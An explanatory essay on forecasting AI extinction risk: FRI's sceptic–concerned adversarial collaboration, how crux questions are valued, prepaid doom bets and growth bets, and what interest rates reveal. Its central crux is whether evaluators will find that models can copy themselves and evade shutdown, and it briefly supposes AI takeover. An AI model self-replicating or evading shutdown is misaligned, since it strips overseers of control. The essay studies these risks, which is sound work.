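In an adversarial collaboration, opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one in April and May 2023, partly to answer critics who thought XPT participants had been given too little time to consider the arguments about AI.

The participants were 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The concerned group consisted of AI-safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of the concerned group.

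Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics read a long series of essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI-risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Each had to summarise the other's view, and then the two looked for cruxes.

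The participants forecast a narrower outcome than most people mean by "existential catastrophe". It included only human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people lived permanently under AI control would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast during the project partly because they had come to think this kind of takeover was more likely than extinction.

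The concerned participants' median forecast for 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. At the end, FRI asked everyone to name the best three arguments on each side, and the two groups' answers matched well. The concerned participants knew the sceptics believed that extinction required too many separate failures, that killing everyone would be very hard, and that the case for AI risk lacked real-world evidence. The sceptics could explain why alignment might be difficult and why competition might make developers careless. Still, some people in both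 groups complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and listing an argument doesn't require understanding it well.

FRI also asked for the probability that, at some point before 2100, AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The median concerned participant said 32% and the median sceptic said 1%, so the sceptics were not relying on a few people surviving in remote places either. The ratio between these two forecasts is much smaller than the ratio between 20% and 0.12%, but the difference in percentage points is larger.

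### How to calculate the value of a crux question

The collaboration produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. To choose among them, FRI needed a way to measure how much the answer to a question should change somebody's forecast.

It faced the same problem in a separate project on conditional trees, which *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes as simplified Bayesian networks of informative forecasting questions. An expert starts with a final question, such as whether AI will cause extinction, and names an earlier event that bears on it. The expert then estimates how likely the event is and how likely extinction would be with and without it. Each branch can lead to a further question. If the event is a serious AI-caused disaster by 2030, the expert might ask, on the branch where it happens, whether governments respond with strict controls.

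Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) reports that 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters took part in the study between May 2022 and October 2023. Their final question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) then posted this question and the four most informative earlier questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, so that anyone could forecast how each of the four bears on the final one.

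Four numbers are enough to value a question. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she would raise her forecast to 28%. Her forecast if it doesn't is then already fixed, because the two possibilities have to average out to 20%:

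(20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65 ≈ 15.7%.

The next step is to measure how uncertain she is before and after learning the answer. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₁₀ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₁₀(1 − *p*).

This is zero when *p* is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. The value of the question is her present uncertainty minus the uncertainty she expects to have afterwards:

value = *H*(20%) − [0.35 × *H*(28%) + 0.65 × *H*(15.7%)].

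The table works this out for Alice and for someone who gives the sceptics' median answers to a similar question.

| | Alice | A typical sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of existential catastrophe now | 20% | 0.1% |
| Probability that AI shows the dangerous abilities by 2030 | 35% | 1% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it does | 28% | 1% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it doesn't | 15.7% | 0.09% |
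| Uncertainty now | 0.2173 | 0.003434 |
| Expected uncertainty after learning the answer | 0.2128 | 0.003371 |
| Value of the question | 0.0045 | 0.00006 |
| Share of the greatest possible value | 2.1% | 1.8% |

A question has the greatest possible value if its answer would remove all of a person's uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen. Alice's question was about as good as the concerned group's better cruxes, but she would expect the answer to remove only about 2% of her uncertainty. The same discovery would raise the sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, but the question is worth little to the sceptic in advance because they see only a 1% chance of that discovery.

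A confident sceptic will nearly always get a low value for near-term questions, and this is not a sign of a closed mind. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or higher, because that possibility alone would bring their present forecast above 0.1%.

### What might narrow the gap by 2030

FRI collected forecasts on 33 of the ideas, with participants spending about ten minutes on each and longer on a few of the most promising. The question whose answer would most narrow the groups' disagreement was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

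Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with one sceptic, who put existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and one concerned participant, who put it at 22.9%. They start 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR finds the abilities, the concerned participant would go up to 30.5% and the sceptic would hardly move, so the gap would widen to about 30.3 points. If it doesn't find them, the concerned participant would go down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. The pair's estimates of how likely METR is to find them combine to about 22%, so the expected gap is

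0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

The expected gap between the two sides is only about one point smaller than before. On FRI's logarithmic measure of disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%. Most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned side lowering its forecast if nothing alarming happens.

The same question was still the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs. Some concerned participants thought a positive finding might be reassuring, because it would show that evaluators could detect dangerous abilities in time.

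The groups also differed on which questions were most informative, and each group's top question was about the views of people it already trusted. For the concerned group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their own probability of catastrophe had halved. If they did, the median concerned forecast would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's forecast would not change. The sceptics' most informative question was whether, in 2030, the median XPT superforecaster would put the probability of AI extinction at 5% or more.

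The answers to many questions about what AI can do would change participants' forecasts surprisingly little. For example, if AI solved novel mathematics problems by 2030, the median sceptic would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant would lower theirs slightly.

The growth results are the most relevant to the dispute with economists. Neither group's median forecast would change if economic growth in the United States averaged 4% or more a year from 2023 to 2030. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and AI risk, and many did not consider 4% especially surprising.

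FRI made an exception to its 2030 limit to ask whether world growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and even the lowest concerned forecast (15%) was above the highest sceptical one (11.2%). Ten participants thought such growth would make existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Both groups were split, because some members saw a boom as a sign that people could control very powerful AI and others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. Treating a growth forecast as a risk forecast therefore requires an assumption that even the concerned researchers disagreed about. Learning whether such growth occurred would be expected to increase disagreement between the groups by about 5%.

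No single near-term question explains much of the gap. For each participant's own best question, the median value is 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. Several events together could matter more, but FRI didn't ask about combinations, and adding up the values wouldn't work because many of the events would tend to happen together.

The conditional forecasts are also shaky. Participants estimated the probability of existential catastrophe if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents before 2030. The concerned group's median was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. The second figure is lower than their forecast without any incidents. Individual answers in that group ranged from 6% to 90%. Participants were also poor at predicting what would change their forecasts. Concerned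 forecasters often expected new policies to make little difference, but several later lowered their forecasts because policymakers had started paying attention.

A shared list of questions may also miss how people think. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's whole model, entering one's own probabilities and looking at the resulting forecast. This would show whether two people disagree about the probabilities or about which steps matter, although someone has to write the model down first.

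### The next thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a much longer period. The set included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. These are the median probabilities that at least one of them would happen:

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
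| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| The whole period | 40% | 30% |

The rows don't add up exactly because the median in each may belong to a different person.

The groups differ partly over the timing of the danger rather than its size, but the difference between their forecasts also depends on which outcomes are counted. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's median was about 170 times the sceptical group's. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high. Extending the period to a thousand years reduces the ratio to 1.3. Measured in percentage points, widening the set of outcomes does not narrow the gap. For the wider set, the gap is 27 points by 2100 and shrinks to 10 only over the full thousand years.

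Both groups expected very capable AI by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would by then exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045 and the median sceptic in 2450, though three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

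Sceptics explained the delay by saying that some important tasks would still need people and that robots would lag behind software. They also thought people might develop powerful AI but not use it widely, because of its cost or a deliberate decision. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. Cowen and other economists give similar reasons for expecting slow adoption.

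### Objections to the studies

The choice of participants is a serious problem for using the medians as estimates of the risk. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s announcement suggests that experts willing to spend months on such an unusual project may also be more open than most to unusual ideas. FRI accepts that the people who signed up are not representative of experts in their fields.

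FRI chose participants for the adversarial collaboration because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% is largely a result of that selection. This is a reasonable way to search for cruxes, since articulate opponents are more useful than a representative sample. It is less suitable for testing whether debate can change minds, because the sceptics had already gone through the XPT and finished with forecasts below 1%, which probably made them harder to persuade than most people.

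Scott Alexander suspected that many of the XPT's participants, perhaps even some of its AI experts, had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. FRI says its experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. The 2023 study is a good reply to Alexander's suspicion, because its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on AI alone and still barely changed their forecasts. It can't show that either group has the right expertise. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for only 214 days.

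Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit reliably. In a survey of the public that FRI ran alongside the XPT, the median estimate of extinction risk was about 5% when people answered in percentages, and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing different examples. An FRI employee replied that the effect was probably weaker in the tournament, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The critic answered that an effect a thousand times weaker would still be enormous. Even a weaker effect could matter a good deal when comparing the groups, because the difference between 0.12% and 1% may depend partly on how people are used to expressing very low probabilities, though it could hardly explain the difference between 0.12% and 20%.

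Neither study had a separate group of economists. The XPT included a question about explosive growth, but it was answered by superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. In the 2023 study, economists appeared only as judges. FRI planned to ask the Clark Center's panel of American economists whether AI had passed the 95% threshold, and more than 60% of them would have to agree that it had.

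The sceptics shared some of the economists' arguments, relying on slow adoption and on tasks that still need people. Economists' forecasts might still differ from theirs, because people can share reasons and reach different probabilities, as the concerned group's split over growth shows. Economists might also name different cruxes. A superforecaster may be waiting for other superforecasters to change their minds, while an economist who expects bottlenecks might learn more from seeing a company automate its own research. FRI could test this by repeating the exercise with economists as one of the two groups.

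## Bets on catastrophe and on growth

FRI's two main studies did not include economists, but a few economists have bet their own money on this dispute. Bryan Caplan has made at least five bets connected with AI. Benjamin Moll joined a bet on economic growth in August 2026, in which the two sides staked a total of $300,000. A bet requires both sides to agree on exact terms and costs the loser money, whereas a wrong survey answer about 2100 costs the forecaster nothing. But a bet on extinction is hard to design, and the odds in any of these bets are easy to misread as probabilities.

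### Why the optimist has to pay first

An ordinary bet on extinction fails because only the side betting on survival can collect. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist bet $100 on whether humanity will still exist in ten years. *Doom loans*, a blog post on the problem, explains that the pessimist loses $100 if humanity survives and can't collect the $100 if it doesn't. Even someone who is 99% sure of extinction should therefore refuse the bet at any odds.

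Prediction markets on extinction have the same defect. Nobody could collect on a share that pays $1 if humanity dies out, so its owner can profit only by selling it beforehand. Sceptics may have little reason to push the price down, because they have to tie up money until the market closes. If that is 13 years away and they could earn 2% a year elsewhere, they should pay no more than 77 cents for a share that pays $1 if humanity survives. The market's "probability of extinction" could then stay at 23% even if nobody believed it. Using play money reduces the harm from mistakes, but a correct forecast of extinction still earns no points.

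In a prepaid bet, the optimist pays the pessimist at the start. The pessimist can spend the money before any catastrophe, and repays a larger sum if the world still exists on the agreed date.

### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

In January 2017, Caplan sent Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. If misaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation.

Under the terms Caplan published in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He would therefore win even if a disaster killed 99% of humanity, or if an AI took permanent control but left people alive. He would also technically win if someone deliberately used an AI under their control to end the world. The bet covers extinction from only one cause and excludes the other outcomes that AI-risk researchers worry about.

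Financially, it is a loan that the borrower never has to repay if the world ends. Money that doubles in 13 years grows at

2^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 5.5% a year,

and since the $200 rises with prices, this is a real interest rate.

Let *p* be the pessimist's probability that the world ends before repayment, and *r* the real rate at which they discount future money. The $100 is worth taking if it exceeds the expected cost of repayment in today's money, (1 − *p*) × $200 / (1 + *r*)^13. The pessimist breaks even when

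*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 / 2.

| Pessimist's real discount rate | Probability of doom at which they break even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Someone paying 15% on a credit card should take Caplan's money even if they think extinction is impossible.

Yudkowsky's minimum probability of doom can be inferred from the bet only if he couldn't borrow more cheaply elsewhere. In that case, at a discount rate of 2%, he must have put doom by 2030 at 35% or more. But if a bank had lent him $100 at a real rate of 3%, he would owe about $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and nothing if the world ended. The loan would be a better deal than the bet whether he put doom at 1% or 99%.

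The same problem affects Caplan's side. Invested at 2%, his $100 would grow to $129 by 2030 if the world survived, and would be as useless to him as the bet if it didn't. As long as he would have saved the money anyway and trusted Yudkowsky to pay, the bet was attractive no matter how likely he thought doom was. Caplan recognizes this and calls it primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. Those rates are in a sense a collective bet on the future by everyone who borrows or saves.

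Yudkowsky also had a motive unrelated to profit. He asked Caplan to mention that he strongly preferred the world not to end and was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets by losing to him. Because he had that motive and only $100 was at stake, his acceptance is poor evidence that he assigned any particular probability to the world ending.

A prepaid bet also can't distinguish pessimists from people who expect a utopia. *Doom loans* points out that money would stop mattering in either case, so someone who expects AI to make everybody extremely rich could also happily take $100 now and promise $200 later.

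A win for Caplan in 2030 would also be very weak evidence about whose forecast was right. Someone who put the chance of extinction by then at 10% and someone who put it at 0.1% would both have expected to survive, and survival is only about 1.1 times as likely on the second forecast as on the first (0.999/0.9).

### Colbourn's bets

For nine years nobody else took Caplan's offer. In 2026, Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, accepted $250 from Caplan and agreed to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 1 January 2030. Caplan considers this a much better deal than the first bet because his money would double in under four years.

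Colbourn already had a larger bet running with Vasco Grilo. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) says he had become sceptical of work on existential risk and wanted more money for animal welfare. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice in January 2028.

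| Prepaid bet | Paid first | Owed if the world survives | Real interest rate | Pessimist breaks even at (discounting at 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in 2030 | 5.5% | 35% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 21% | 46% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in 2030 | At least 19% | At least 46% |

In 2024, Grilo guessed that the annual risk of human extinction over the next decade was one in ten million, while Colbourn thought that AGI was zero to five years away and that doom was about 90% likely once it arrived. In the discussion below the post, Colbourn put the chance that he would never have to repay at about 50%.

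Colbourn's figure is close to the break-even point, but Grilo's is far below it. By his own calculation, Grilo would do better than his usual investments if he received 60% of the promised money on average. He could therefore have accepted the bet while thinking there was a 40% chance that Colbourn would not pay, because of extinction or for any other reason. That he accepted it is consistent with his estimate of one in ten million, but also with estimates millions of times higher.

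Several commenters thought Colbourn's bet was a mistake. One, Zach Stein-Perlman, argued that Colbourn could instead borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI and repay perhaps €15,000 four years later. Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency charged about 10% interest a year, a rate that could rise. Even with those constraints, the bet was an expensive way for him to borrow.

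But he had reasons to pay extra. He thought PauseAI could do far more good with the money immediately than with twice as much in 2028, and he wanted to show publicly that he was sincere. He also hoped that his start-up investments and cryptocurrency would more than double in value if the world survived, a hope that someone with no fear of AI could share.

### Collateral, credit and default

If the pessimist puts money aside for the repayment, most of the benefit disappears. To guarantee $200 in 2030, someone earning a real return of 2% a year would have had to set aside about $155 in 2017. Yudkowsky would have received $100 and set aside $155, leaving him with $55 less to spend before the end of the world. A commenter on Grilo's post concluded that a bet on doom can't be good for the pessimist unless they plan to spend all their money before the repayment date.

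Without collateral, the optimist is making an unsecured loan to someone who expects never to repay it and so has good reason to spend the money. A commenter on Econlib (2012) observes that futures exchanges avoid this problem by letting traders risk only cash they have already deposited. In this bet, however, a deposit would tie up the money that the pessimist wants to spend before the catastrophe.

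Colbourn offered his reputation, which he said he valued more than the sums involved. Another commenter doubted that this was enough, since a damaged reputation matters little to someone who expects everyone to die soon. Colbourn answered that taking short-term gains at everyone else's expense was the attitude that had created the danger. Grilo found him credible, partly because his motive was altruistic, and expected to realise 90% of the bet's potential benefits.

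A house would be better security than cash, because the owner can keep living in it while the bet runs. Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000 and could have sold a rental house to repay it, but he had heard that courts probably would not enforce such a contract. Cryptocurrency held in a smart contract could also serve as security, but it would need to be worth far more than the debt in case its price collapsed.

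Default risk also distorts the implied interest rate. An optimist who thinks there is a 30% chance that Colbourn will fail to pay even if everyone survives should expect €14,000 back, on average, for €10,000. That is a real return of just under 10% a year instead of 21%, and much of the difference is the price of unsecured credit.

### What a refusal to bet means

Economists sometimes treat unwillingness to bet as a sign that AI-risk researchers don't believe their own forecasts. The collateral problem is one good reason to refuse. *You can't really bet on doom*, a LessWrong post, adds that a forecaster could be right about the danger and wrong about the date. Someone who bets on collapse by 2030 could lose everything in a boom and then die when the collapse comes in 2032. The post also compares a belief in doom with a terminal diagnosis. Research on people who learn that they will soon die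 finds that, medical bills aside, most change their spending surprisingly little. So if people who put the chance of doom at 10% or even 50% also go on living much as before, that is only weak evidence that they are insincere.

*Betting on AI risk* looks for something better than a private bet, such as a note that a bank could write for a rich client and that would pay out in an AI collapse. Its writer first suspected that Yudkowsky was wrong to say nobody could trade on sudden doom, but came to agree with him. Someone who expects visible trouble before the catastrophe should still be able to find something to bet on, because other people would become alarmed before the end.

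### Bets on growth

A bet on growth avoids the worst of these problems, because both sides expect to be alive when it pays. If one side risks *a* to win *b*, the bet breaks even at a probability of

*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

In July 2023, Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, made separate bets with Ted Sanders and Caplan that explosive growth would arrive by 2043. Caplan gives the terms in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins the bet with Sanders if either world output or world energy consumption rises more than 30% above its previous yearly peak. He wins the bet with Caplan only if output does. Barnett expects the number of AI workers to grow far faster than a human population can.

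Caplan replies that hundreds of bottlenecks stand in the way, above all political ones. He asks how world output could more than double in a year when it takes a decade to get the right building permits. Barnett would win with any growth over 30%, so the objection about permits is weaker than it would be against a doubling, but it still applies.

Caplan's "feast or famine" bet is with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky suspects that AI will transform the world economy but is undecided whether the result will be very good or very bad. Karnofsky wins if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that he is the judge and promises to count production that official statistics miss, such as things that autonomous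 AI systems build in space for their own purposes.

Quadrupling in 20 years takes average growth of 7.2% a year, which is far below most definitions of explosive growth. But if the economy grew by only 3% a year for the first 15 years, it would have to grow by about 21% a year for the last five.

The largest bet began as an exchange on X. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level from at least a year earlier. Otherwise, Moll and Andrew Ho win. Moll, who doubts that double-digit growth is coming soon, staked $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000. Ho staked $200,000 against Albanie and Cohen.

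To prevent easy wins, the terms exclude rebounds from recessions and count only human beings in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. The bet settles as soon as any data release shows a qualifying quarter.

| Bet | What the side expecting dramatic change needs | Deadline | Its stake, against the other side's | Implied probability | Equivalent annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
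| Barnett–Sanders | World output or energy use over 30% above its peak | January 2043 | $1,000 against $4,000, in stock-fund units | 20% | 1.1% |
| Barnett–Caplan | World output over 30% above its peak | January 2043 | $500 against $2,000, in stock-index units | 20% | 1.1% |
| Karnofsky–Caplan | World output quadruples or halves | End of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000, inflation-adjusted | 16.7% | 0.9% |
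| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | US GDP per person at least 15% above its peak | End of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000, inflation-adjusted | 20% | 3.0% |

The last column assumes a constant hazard rate. The 2026 bet implies an annual chance more than two and a half times as high as Barnett's bets do, but its threshold is lower and it covers one country, which can grow faster than the world. The median superforecaster in the XPT gave a 2.5% chance of world growth above 15% by 2100.

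Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the dispute between Moll's side and MacAskill's genuine and important, and sides with Moll. In the bet, someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously is betting on a boom. Yglesias explains that people worried about AI safety mostly give bullish investment advice, such as buying Nvidia shares, because both their fears and the optimists' hopes depend on AI becoming extremely powerful.

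### Why the odds are not clean probabilities

The 4:1 odds only put a limit on what each side believes. If money were all that mattered, accepting the bet would imply that MacAskill thinks the boom has at least a 20% chance and that Moll thinks it has at most a 20% chance. Moll's estimate could be 1% and MacAskill's 60%, so the 20% implied by the odds they accepted should not be read as an average of their views.

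Even those limits shift once the value of money changes. In a boom people are richer, so an extra dollar does less for them. Suppose a bettor is *m* times as rich if the boom happens as they would be otherwise. Using Jones's γ for how fast extra consumption loses its value, a dollar in the boom is worth 1/*m*^γ as much as a dollar without one. In a 4:1 bet with stakes adjusted for inflation, both sides then break even when

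*p* / (1 − *p*) = *m*^γ / 4.

| How much richer the boom makes the bettor | Break-even probability, log utility (γ = 1) | Break-even probability, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No richer | 20% | 20% |
| 15% | 22% | 25% |
| 50% | 27% | 36% |
| Twice as rich | 33% | 50% |
| Five times as rich | 56% | 86% |

Someone on MacAskill's side would therefore need to put the chance of a boom above 20% to accept the bet, and someone on Moll's side could accept it even with an estimate above 20%. The effect is modest if the bet pays out in the first fast year and the winner spends the money immediately. It is much larger if the winner expects the boom to continue, because people spend according to the income they expect. MacAskill's own case is different because, if he wins, Moll must give the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or existential risk. The value of the money to him therefore depends on how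 much good such a charity could still do by then.

Barnett's bets reduce this distortion by setting the stakes in shares of an American stock index. Caplan says they chose this because $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett were right. With log utility, the correction is exact if the boom raises share prices by the same proportion as the bettors' incomes. If γ is 2 and incomes double, the break-even probability would still be 33%.

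Other people have a reason to bet on outcomes that would hurt them. A commenter on *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, says that he might bet on a bad election result so that he would have some consolation if it happened. A translator who expects an AI boom to destroy their job could bet on the boom for the same reason, even at odds that lose money on average. Someone with a large holding in Nvidia might insure themselves by betting against the boom.

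Extinction also matters to growth bets, because nobody collects or pays after it. A member of MacAskill's side who saw a 10% chance of extinction before any boom would break even with an 18% chance of a boom (20% of the remaining 90%). Karnofsky's bet pays out only if both men live to see it resolved, so the "famine" half covers a ruined economy that they both survive, but not extinction. It also covers disasters unrelated to AI. One reader of Caplan's post put Karnofsky's chances at about 10% and attributed a big part of that to war.

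Odds can also mislead when the stakes are small, because a person of ordinary means can afford to bet $100 just to make a point. The blog post on bets as forecasts lists this among several reasons for caution, including that the public hears about only some bets and that a person willing to bet may know something the other side doesn't. Ho's $200,000 probably reflects sincere belief, but nobody has put it in escrow, and the whole bet is an honour commitment under its terms.

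Bettors also choose which bets to accept. Caplan had won all 23 of his resolved bets when the post appeared, most of them at even odds, and Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) has nine questions on whether he will win others. At least one win was lucky. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline. But he mostly waits for people with strong, unrealistic opinions and bets against them. His record shows good judgement about which claims are exaggerated, but it is weaker evidence about AI, where he is betting that the future will resemble the past and has already misjudged AI badly once.

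### Bets on nearer events

Caplan made that misjudgement about his own exams. In January 2023, he reported in *AI Bet!* that ChatGPT had got a D on his labour economics midterm. He thought at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised, and he bet Barnett $500 at even odds that by 30 January 2029 no AI would get an A on five of his six most recent midterms. Barnett prepaid his stake.

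Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, a clear A and matching the fourth-best mark in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would not have been surprised by a C that year and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam had a 50% chance of an A and the results were independent, an AI would get at least five As out of six about 11% of the time, so his even-odds bet looked very safe when he made it. After GPT-4's result, he put his chance of winning at 10% to 15%.

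Caplan first suspected that his blog post had ended up in the training data, though friends who knew the subject assured him that it had not. A new exam was a better check, and in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he reports that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90 on a test where 50 earned an A. In early 2025, a play-money market gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning the bet, according to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. The bet officially runs until 2029, but he admitted in July 2023 that Barnett seemed likely to win.

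Barnett had been too sceptical himself. He and Tamay Besiroglu had offered to bet at even odds that AI would reach no more than one of a list of milestones by January 2026. The list included scores above 80% on every part of a broad knowledge test and above 90% on a set of mathematics problems. He later said that his timelines had been too long and that he hadn't realised he would lose if past trends merely continued.

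Bets on events like these work well because people can check the result within a few years and the loser is still around to pay. *You can't really bet on doom* recommends them to people with high estimates of risk, on the grounds that a forecaster who is right about a series of smaller events becomes more convincing about catastrophe. Grilo has also made a $2,000 bet with the superforecaster David Manheim that American unemployment in 2027 will stay below 8%.

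The outcome of such bets depends heavily on their wording. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus staked $5,000 against $25,000, an implied probability of 16.7%, on a crash by the end of 2026. They defined a crash mainly by revenue, requiring at least two of annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and a quarter in which Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post later pointed out that both AI companies had passed their thresholds so comfortably that a crash under these rules was no longer possible. Investment and share prices could still collapse while customers kept paying, and the person who predicted a crash would lose the bet.

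A bet with too many conditions can be lost even if no economic upheaval occurs. The writer Freddie deBoer has bet that the economy will still look ordinary in February 2029, and he wins only if every one of his conditions holds. One is that no official occupational category loses half its jobs. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, warns that some tiny category might shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000 for reasons specific to that occupation, and gives deBoer about a 60% chance of winning. Ten independent conditions with a 95% chance each would produce the same figure, so a low chance of winning doesn't necessarily mean a high chance of upheaval.

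Caplan readily admitted that the exam bet had changed his mind about the pace of AI, but in 2026 he still scoffed at the idea that AI could cause extinction. A more relevant bet would be on FRI's best crux, whether evaluators will find by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves and evade shutdown. The median forecast was 25% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. If the concerned side staked $100 on yes against the sceptics' $900, then by those forecasts the concerned side would expect to gain $150 on average and the sceptics $90. Neither side would need to pay in advance.

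## What market prices can reveal

Caplan called his wager with Yudkowsky mainly a bet on real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real rates would be high if investors expected explosive growth or extinction soon. Real rates were low when they first made the argument in January 2023, so they concluded that either AI would take decades to transform the world or investors were badly wrong.

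### Saving for a future that may not come

Someone who expects to be dead in ten years has no use for savings after that, and someone who expects to be ten times richer has little need of them. Both would save less and borrow more, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract the remaining lenders. With steady growth and a constant risk,

*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is time preference (how much people prefer spending now to spending later), δ is the annual hazard rate of extinction and *g* is growth in consumption per person. As in Jones's model, γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value.

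If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 3%. Adding an extinction risk of 1% a year, close to Hubinger's minimum, raises the rate to 4%. Growth of 15% a year, with no extinction risk, raises it from 3% to 16%, or from 5% to 31% if γ is 2. A boom that was certain to happen would therefore be far easier to see in interest rates than a one-in-ten chance of extinction within a decade.

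But nobody is certain of a boom. A bond's payment is worth nothing to anyone after extinction and little to a buyer who has become rich, so the bond's price depends mainly on how likely an ordinary future is. If a boom has probability *p* and would add Δ*g* to growth throughout the life of a *T*-year bond, the yield rises by

−ln(1 − *p* × (1 − e^(−γΔ*gT*))) / *T*.

For extinction with probability *p*, the rise is −ln(1 − *p*) / *T*. The table applies these formulas to a ten-year bond, with ordinary growth at 2%.

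| What investors expect over the next ten years | Rise in real yield, γ = 1 | Rise in real yield, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk of 1% a year | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% chance of extinction | 6.9 points | 6.9 points |
| 5% chance of 15% growth throughout | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 20% chance of 15% growth throughout | 1.6 points | 2.0 points |
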